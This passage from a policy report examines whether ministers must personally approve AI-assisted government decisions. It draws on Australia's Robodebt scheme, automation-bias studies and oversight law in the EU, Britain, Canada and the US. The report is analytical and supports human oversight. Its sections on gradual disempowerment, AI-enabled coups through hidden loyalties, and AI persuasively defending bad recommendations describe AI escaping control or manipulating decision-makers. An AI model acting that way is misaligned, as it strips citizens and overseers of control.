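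The two inquiries differ most over Morrison. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he might be responsible to Cabinet for his department's failings, but found no personal dishonesty. Departments often disagreed early in developing a proposal and resolved their differences later. Ministers took the final proposal as an assurance from the department heads that it identified and explained all the issues, and Morrison was not a lawyer who could have recognised its flaws. The Royal Commission had rejected as untrue his evidence that officials told him averaging was an established practice, but the anti-corruption commission heard evidence that compliance officers had long used it as a last resort, after looking for better information.

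This case gives fairly strong support to the objection that accountability is nominal. The two adverse findings came eleven years after the Cabinet decision and led to no referral for prosecution, and the person who had signed the first document went on to lead the country. But investigators were able to find out how the legal warning disappeared because there was a record of who wrote, changed and approved each document. Weak accountability also seems a poor reason to remove the people to whom it applies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, opening algorithms to independent experts, and allowing inquiries into the conduct of former agency heads. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the changes to the budget process.

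AI would make the warranty harder to rely on. If an AI system had drafted the proposal and left out averaging, Morrison would have relied on an assurance that nobody had given. Investigators could question Withnell about his intentions and find that he had misled his colleagues. With an AI system, they could examine its logs, but they could sanction no one unless an official had vouched for the brief. A minister who relies on an AI-written brief therefore needs a named official to vouch for it.

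### Choosing between values

A forecast can estimate what a policy will do, but someone must still decide which effects matter more. The people who live with the result have the best claim to choose who decides, and to replace that person for deciding badly. So an official whom the public can remove should choose between competing values, however good the forecast is.

Take the choice between jobs and stable prices. Economists often score outcomes with a formula such as

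L = (π − 2)² + λ(u − 5)²

where π is inflation in per cent, 2 is the inflation target, u is the unemployment rate, and 5 is taken here as the lowest rate the economy can sustain. A lower score is better. The number λ is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. Suppose an AI system forecasts perfectly that one policy will bring 4 per cent inflation and 5 per cent unemployment, and that another will bring 2 per cent inflation and 7 per cent unemployment. The first policy scores 4 and the second scores 4λ. Anyone with a λ above 1 should prefer the policy that protects jobs, and anyone with a λ below 1 should prefer the one that protects prices. A better forecast could correct the inflation and unemployment figures but could not supply λ.

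Values also influence which conclusions people accept. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Robodebt's designers decided that a mismatch in the records was strong enough evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The scheme later sent 20,000 notifications a week on this basis, some about income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. This seemingly technical choice shifted the burden of errors from the state to people on low incomes.

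Leaving such choices to politicians is risky because they have interests of their own. A minister facing an election may favour jobs now even if inflation rises after the vote, which is one reason economists give for preferring fixed policy rules to political discretion. Robodebt also offered political rewards. The government expected the package that contained it to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, and Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission was struck by how far public servants went to oblige ministers looking for savings. An AI system does not stand for election, and it could apply weights drawn from surveys of what the public wants.

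But those weights would still come from someone, whether the designers, the officials who configured the system or the people who wrote the survey questions. Removing the minister could replace the minister's self-interest with theirs, which voters cannot see. A politician's wish for re-election is also useful because it gives voters influence over the politician. A survey would not always settle the matter either, since a majority's preferences can be circular, like those of the three ministers choosing between a VAT cut, cash transfers and loans.

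The objection does support a change in procedure. Elected officials could set and publish the weights before they know which policy the weights will favour, then let people or systems that don't face election apply them. The officials would still choose the values, but would have less room to adjust them for their own convenience.

### Situations without precedent

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work Danaher cites as evidence that algorithms predict better than experts, also described an exception. In his example, a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so any sensible person would ignore its prediction.

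Applied to government, the argument is that a person should be able to stop an automated system because they may notice something its data or objectives leave out. Automated systems extrapolate from past cases, and governments sometimes face situations that those cases do not cover, in which a mistake could be large and hard to reverse.

Current AI systems handle unusual cases better than Meehl's formula. A language model given the news of the broken leg would revise its prediction, and its training data might include relevant episodes that a minister had never heard of. Human reviewers often override good predictions for bad reasons. Lack of precedent handicaps people too, so the argument for a human decision-maker rests on the chance that a person will make different mistakes from the system, and on the need for someone with the authority to change the system's objectives when they no longer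 fit.

During a bank run or a cyberattack, waiting an hour for an accountable official to decide may do more damage than a wrong decision would. A government can reduce this problem by approving certain emergency measures in advance, provided they are temporary and reversible. For instance, it might allow a system to block suspicious payments for six hours, after which the block would lapse unless an official extended it.

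Delay is more useful when a decision is easy to make and hard to undo. Robodebt took 41 days to get from the first document to Cabinet approval, but more than four and a half years passed before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. A legal opinion from the Solicitor-General in September 2019 helped to end the scheme. Getting that opinion in 2015 would have taken a few weeks.

Robodebt also shows that the power to correct individual errors is not enough. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in each case but kept using the method on everyone else. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The department paused the scheme that January, but resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme complied with the law. To correct an error in an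 automated system, someone must be able to stop the system and have accurate information when deciding whether to do so.

### Governments that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take control away from people without any sudden takeover. Citizens influence the state by voting, and also because it depends on them to pay taxes, fight in its wars and staff its offices. If AI systems produce most of the taxable wealth and do most of the work of soldiers and officials, the state will depend on its citizens much less and have less reason to serve them. People should keep real control over government while they still have the leverage to insist on it.

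There is some historical evidence that governments respond more to citizens they depend on. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and tend to respond less to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens.

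Officials matter in this argument because they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this also gives rulers a reason to replace them with AI. An AI system that its owners control will not take bribes, build an independent power base or object to an order for reasons of conscience.

A rule that a minister must approve every decision would do little to prevent this loss of human influence. The paper describes a future in which politicians formally make the decisions but ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the current law is. People would still sign every law while their influence faded, and their approval could even make the loss harder to notice.

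Critics have questioned how likely such a future is. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. People may also resist. Robodebt ended because welfare recipients, journalists, tribunal members and two people who went to court kept challenging it. But they succeeded in a country where a court could bind the government. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once a state no longer needs the people who make such institutions work. No state has reached that point, so the argument rests more on analogy and plausible incentives than on direct evidence.

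A more practical difficulty is that a country that keeps people in its army and administration may fall behind one that replaces them, and its leaders will feel pressure to do the same. The paper makes this point and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If the pressure comes from other countries, one government can do little alone, so any answer would have to include some form of international agreement.

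On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement on human control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He was most concerned about AI that could build improved versions of itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. He plans to pursue an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20.

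The statement is about human control of AI systems in general. It does not address AI advice to ministers or require a minister to approve each policy decision. Burnham did say that elected governments should shape the future of AI, which is a demand for control over AI's goals and limits.

### One leader with obedient AI

A president who personally approved everything a perfectly obedient AI system did would satisfy a simple demand for a human in the loop. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why this would be dangerous. Leaders who wanted to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, some of whom refused. AI systems that can do the same work would remove that obstacle.

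The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI that is good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which means limiting how far they obey the people in charge.

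This danger is a reason to divide control among several people with independent powers rather than give it to one person. Suppose a leader's unlawful order can be carried out only if five officials all cooperate, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If AI carries out the order without them, no official has the chance to refuse. If all five rely on the same misleading brief, and so all refuse or all comply, the chance of a refusal is only 30 per cent.

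Robodebt had many officials who were independent on paper. The finance department and others reviewed the proposal before it reached Cabinet, and none raised a problem with how it presented averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also listed four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, that were no real hindrance to the scheme. The Ombudsman depended on explanations from the departments it was investigating, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made those decisions easier to ignore. The commission recommended a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, stronger powers to obtain information, and publishing significant tribunal rulings.

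Independent powers could prevent a government from acting in an emergency if every official could veto every measure. Giving officials and institutions different powers reduces this risk. A minister could decide, parliament could set the limits, an auditor could inspect the AI system without the minister's permission, and a court could suspend the decision. None of them could control the whole process alone, and most decisions would need only one approval in advance.

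### When a person must make each decision

The strongest arguments for having a person make every high-stakes decision are that these decisions require choosing between values and that some situations are unprecedented. For a decision like Germany's VAT cut, nobody can settle in advance how much weight to give each goal or which exceptions to allow. When a decision recurs with the same trade-off each time, people can choose the weights once and let a system apply them, as long as someone can tell when conditions have changed and stop the system.

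Accountability requires a person to make each decision only when nobody could foresee what the system would do. If its behaviour is predictable, an official can fairly be held accountable for adopting it, as ministers and department heads should have been for Robodebt's averaging formula.

For government to remain legitimate and under human control, people must decide the system's goals and limits. Citizens can authorise it, through parliament, to make a defined range of decisions, provided they can understand and challenge how it uses that authority. A state stays dependent on its people only if it has officials and judges who can refuse an order or halt a system, and a minister's signature on every decision cannot replace them.

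## When human approval becomes a formality

An official can have full legal power over a decision but little practical control over it. Suppose an AI system sends a finance minister a twelve-page brief at eight in the evening. It recommends a temporary VAT cut, and she must announce something the next morning. The system chose the facts in the brief, she saw its recommendation before forming her own view, and checking its forecast would take a week. If the ministry has stopped making its own forecasts, nobody can offer her another one, yet she will still have to answer for the cut if it fails.

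Researchers have tested several of these pressures, though hardly ever on ministers. Most participants were online workers, doctors, cadets or members of the public, and most tasks had a known right answer.

### The first figure on the page

A brief directs a minister's attention before it recommends anything. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When they saw an algorithm's estimate of the defendant's risk, they unknowingly gave risk more weight relative to the other factors a judge should consider. A brief that puts economic growth on the first page and poor families in an annex could plausibly affect a minister in the same way. This finding probably applies to ministers better than any other on deference, because the participants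 had to balance competing aims and some of them did so as part of their jobs.

The recommendation then works as an anchor, a first figure that pulls later judgements towards it. Researchers measure the pull with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the minister expected the tax cut to raise consumption by 10 billion euros and settled on 20 billion after the system forecast 30 billion, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

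In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how AI advice affected the judgement of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI's figure influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates between 6 and 11 per cent.

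Some of this influence is reasonable. If an adviser is independent and about as good as you are, moving halfway towards the advice is roughly right, but people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way. The AI also made the pathologists more accurate overall. But they had formed their own estimates beforehand, and a minister who opens the brief without one has nothing to compare with the system's figure.

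### Little time and a lot to check

The pathologists judged half of the images under a time limit. On those images, they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when it misled them, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

Checking also takes effort, which people tend to avoid. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them.

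People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as an example of how mental shortcuts lead to automation bias. However, these people also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the others. The extra work made them more likely to accept the system's figures, which is harmful only if the system is wrong often enough.

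The kinds of error people missed matter more for government. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the accounting rules to see the mistake, they caught only 31 per cent. In one table the supposed AI's figure was right for a technical reason, but 79 per cent of participants rejected it.

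These were laypeople spending about a minute on each table, and a ministry's analysts should do better. But the order of difficulty probably still holds. A minister's office will notice that a total doesn't add up long before it notices that the forecast assumes shops will pass on the whole tax cut.

People check less carefully when they have to approve things repeatedly, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also report that software developers treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and that users take fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy. A competent Cabinet brief has both, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

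### Arguing with the system

The minister could question the system about its recommendation as a safeguard, but this would also give the system more chances to persuade her.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

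The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

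The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it gives. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A minister differs from these participants because she has party commitments, advisers and a career at stake. She may also know more about the issue, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who did. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, whereas an advisory system is supposed to inform. Still, a system that has made a bad recommendation can answer each of her objections with three hundred words of evidence that she has no time to check, and she could reasonably conclude that its analysis covers everything.

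### Losing the people who could disagree

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described as an "irony of automation" that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to intervene when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who use AI agents, and cite studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities. Some of their evidence is preliminary or self-reported.

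Ministers have less of this skill to lose, since few of them could build an economic forecast themselves. The danger is that their staff will lose it. If a finance ministry lets an AI system produce its forecasts for ten years, its senior economists will retire and their successors will never have built a model from scratch. The minister will still have staff who can explain the system's forecast, but none who can tell her that it is wrong and offer a better one. Outside institutes could do this instead, unless they have come to depend on similar systems.

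Experience seems to make people less likely to defer to AI. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with them. A ministry that stops training experts would therefore lose both its alternative forecasts and the people most willing to reject a bad AI forecast.

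### Taking the blame

Detroit police once arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. As Green recounts, all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and his department's leaders had chosen to use it.

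The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame, protecting the organisation that chose the technology and the company that sold it. This differs from a responsibility gap because people do blame someone, but it is the wrong person.

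A minister who chose the system is more like the police chief than the detective, and it is fair to blame her for relying on it. She would be in the detective's position if the prime minister's office had imposed the system on her and denied her the means to question it. Civil servants are at greater risk of unfair blame. If a named official must vouch for every AI-written brief, as the Robodebt case suggests one should, that official needs enough time and data to check it and the authority to refuse, because otherwise the requirement only determines who will be blamed for errors.

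### What the rules assume

Governments have mostly responded to these risks by requiring human involvement. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone sign. Fourteen emphasise that people must keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely, though they suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information.

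Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. American judges often detain people whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London believed facial recognition matches three times as often as the matches were correct. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand an algorithm can make them trust it more even when it is wrong.

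His second criticism is that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld a man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But consulting a score is pointless if it may never change a sentence, and if it may, the court's worries about errors and bias remain. A government that says its AI system merely informs ministers faces the same problem.

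Green did not choose his 41 documents at random, and ten of them concern controversial American tools for criminal justice and child protection. He published the review in 2022, before language models could write a persuasive brief. Most of his evidence concerns rulings on individuals, and it applies best to officials who handle many similar cases.

### Reviewers who resist

Not everyone defers to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Lack of motivation may therefore explain part of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it, because two of the nine studies also used experts.

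Another encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Military training may also help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such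 as skill in practice rounds.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the advice came from a thoroughly tested source (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it did not (4.6 per cent). Testing made little difference to the public.

The study cannot show that training caused the difference, because the cadets already knew more about AI and the public had taken the test three years earlier, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials it is based on is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to switch.

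The comparison of wrong answers also covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed. The researchers left out the rounds with a hidden feature because nobody could have verified the advice. Economic forecasts are more like those excluded rounds, so the cadets' result gives little evidence of whether a well-trained minister would resist a bad forecast.

### When review adds errors

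A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. One is to approve a bad recommendation, and the other is to overrule a good one. Suppose an AI system errs at rate e, the reviewer catches a share d of its errors, and the reviewer wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations with an error rate of 5 per cent, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors fixes 20 and leaves 30. If the same reviewer wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct recommendations, that adds 47.5 errors on average. The final error rate is 7.75 per cent, which is worse than the 5 per cent rate without review.

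Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds, which happens at f = ed/(1 − e), or about 2.1 per cent here. A reviewer who still overrode 5 per cent of good recommendations would have to catch 95 per cent of the bad ones to break even. The next table uses the same reviewer, with d at 40 per cent and f at 5 per cent, and varies only the quality of the AI system.

| AI error rate | Error rate after review | Break-even value of f |
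|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 5% | 7.75% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 5.55% | 0.4% |

A reviewer who improves a poor system makes a good one worse. Research on people working with AI shows a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues summarise an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results where people had been better than the AI and worsened results where the AI had been better.

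If a reviewer approves everything, d and f are both zero and the error rate stays at 5 per cent. The review only adds a signature and delays the decision.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also finds the right answer, and that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every error. The second assumption is doubtful, given how many conceptual errors the online workers missed. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If approving a bad measure does ten times as much harm as stopping a good one, 1,000 recommendations do 500 units of harm without review and 347.5 with it. With these error rates, review reduces total harm whenever approving a bad measure does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as stopping a good one.

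Wrongly overruling a system can also do more harm than wrongly accepting its output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. If wrongly overruling the system is ten times as harmful as wrongly accepting its output, the same 1,000 recommendations lead to 50 units of harm without review and 505 with it.

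An agency that decides thousands of benefit claims could estimate e, d and f from a sample, but nobody can do so for a one-off decision like Germany's VAT cut. The formula also does not apply to choices between values. If a minister rejects the system's recommendation because she cares more about poor families than the designers did, she has not made an error.

### Helping the reviewer

Several remedies are meant to raise d without raising f. Asking people to record a judgement before they see the AI's has some of the most direct support. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. But it does not remove the problem. The pathologists and the cadets had all given their own answers first, and some still switched to wrong ones. A minister could spend ten minutes writing down which option she favours, what effect she expects and what would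 change her mind. An inquiry could later use the note to see whether the brief had changed her decision.

The evidence on training is mixed. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but earlier research cited by Green found that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Giving people more time probably helps a little. If the pathologists are typical, it should at least limit how far bad advice misleads people. In the emissions experiment, a simple comparison showed almost no link between time spent and accuracy. After adjustment for other differences, slower participants were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. An extra day would help a minister more if they could spend it talking to someone with a different forecast.

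The case for a second, independent analysis rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If two systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases. They will disagree in 9.5 per cent, and the minister can concentrate on those. The benefit shrinks quickly if both systems rely on the same data or make the same assumptions. Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Beck and colleagues warn that when several reviewers see the same machine suggestion, their agreement can make the result look more reliable than it is. The second team should therefore receive the minister's question but not the first team's answer. Having to produce their own analysis would also keep the ministry's economists in practice.

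Agencies could plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Beck and colleagues suggest scattering deliberately wrong items through a task, but they propose this for future research and report no results. An agency that planted 50 errors and saw its staff catch 20 would estimate d, the share of errors caught, at 40 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Planting a false figure in a brief on a real tax cut would be reckless, so ministers would need exercises based on past decisions.

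The choice of reviewer matters too. In the emissions experiment, people with a low opinion of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the scores were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers. If a system errs only 5 per cent of the time, a sceptic who checks every brief could make many bad overrides. A bonus for accuracy made no difference, although 75 pence for the top tenth of participants was a weak incentive.

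Two easier changes follow from the experiments, though nobody appears to have tried them on ministers. One is to limit the length of AI-written briefs and replies, because AI lost its persuasive advantage over debaters when it was held to human length and speed. The other is to make approving a recommendation as much work as rejecting it. If a form requires two pages of reasons for an override but only a signature for approval, tired officials will tend to approve.

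### Proving that review works

Green doubts that remedies like these can fully solve the problem, because governments adopt algorithms for outperforming people at a task and then ask people to check them. He would require institutions to justify an algorithm in two stages before adopting it.

In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how thoroughly it has tested the algorithm. It would also have to run experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who will use the algorithm, to show that people can oversee it as planned. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green models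 this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

Ministers' decisions require a lot of discretion. For such decisions, Green would leave people in charge and let even a trustworthy algorithm contribute only where rigorous research shows that it helps. A finance ministry could test whether AI-written briefs help by giving experienced officials the papers from past budget decisions, some with an AI-written brief and some with a conventional one. It could hide a flawed assumption in some of each and compare how many of the flaws officials found with each kind of brief.

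Ministers have always relied on briefs they could not check. Those who approved Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, were reading a document that civil servants had written. Ministers might miss mistakes in both officials' work and an AI system's. It would be odd to demand proof that they can catch an AI system's mistakes without asking how many of their officials' mistakes they catch now.

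## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

Most laws on human oversight apply to decisions about particular people. For example, once the EU's rules on high-risk AI take effect, a German benefits office that uses AI to help decide one person's unemployment claim will need trained staff who can override it, but a minister who asks a similar system whether to cut the benefit for everyone will have no such duty. Older public law on when officials may delegate their powers does cover general policy, but judges and legislators developed it with human deputies in mind.

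### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, mostly because of their intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the Act's list of stand-alone uses as exhaustive. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including critical infrastructure, public benefits, law enforcement, and justice and democratic processes.

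A developer cannot take a system off the high-risk list just by adding a human reviewer. Systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, for example, can be exempt, but systems that profile people never are. The European Commission's *Essential Services* compares two chatbots. One gives a case handler facts about an applicant for healthcare benefits, such as the applicant's age, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about whether an applicant qualifies for care. It is high-risk even though the case handler makes the final decision, because its answers materially influence that decision.

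The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the oversight rule, lists what developers must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to do. They must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

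Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since the bias often persists despite training and warnings. The organisation using the system also has a duty, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

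These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

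The Act barely covers advice on general policy. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts a judgment for a judge as high-risk, but none of its examples involves drafting a decree or a budget for a minister. Similarly, under the rules on disasters, a system that recommends where to send firefighters during a wildfire is high-risk, while one that identifies flood-prone regions and suggests ways to protect them is not. Yet the flood system could influence a government's spending on flood defences for decades.

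### Scores that decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, according to *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, a summary by the law firm Noerr. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that legislation authorises. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person affected can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Legislation that authorises such decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

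In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited organisations' ability to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign the decision. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which produces scores predicting whether people will repay. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

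The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this depended on a factual finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* reports that the judges also worried that treating a score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because companies could circumvent Article 22.

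By the same reasoning, if a cabinet almost always adopted an AI system's recommendations, the system would in effect be deciding. But Article 22 would not apply to a change in the VAT rate, because that decision does not concern an identified person or rest on that person's data. The test would also be hard to apply to one-off policies. The court could see how much lenders relied on SCHUFA because they had handled many applications. A single tax cut gives no such record, although a cabinet that consulted the same system on every subject would eventually build one up.

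Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. This makes it harder to rely on the signature of someone who didn't consider the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. But the Act allows more automated decisions than EU law does. Organisations may generally make them if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act still covers only significant decisions about individuals, and a human might not become involved until after the decision.

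### Rules for a government's own systems

Canada comes closer to requiring a human in the loop. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in June 2025, applies when a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as a permit applicant. The department first completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The system can decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

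The levels would suit general policy quite well. The highest is for decisions with very large and often irreversible effects, including those on ecosystems and communities' economic interests. But an AI system that advised the cabinet to close a fishery would probably never receive a level, because the cabinet would not be making an administrative decision about a client.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and access to housing, but also critical infrastructure, public safety and strategic assets, so the memorandum covers more than decisions about individuals. It would arguably apply, for example, if the Department of Energy relied mainly on an AI system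 to decide when to sell oil from the national reserve.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to test their high-impact systems, assess their effects, train operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies must also include a fail-safe where practicable, and offer people affected a way to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each output, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use. A later administration could replace the memorandum without Congress's approval. For policy advice, its most important limit is probably the phrase "principal basis". An official who read an AI forecast alongside two others could reasonably say that none of them was the principal basis for the decision.

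### Can a minister hand over the decision?

Statutes give ministers more powers than they could exercise personally. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the order. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Lord Greene explained that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and that the minister must answer to Parliament for it.

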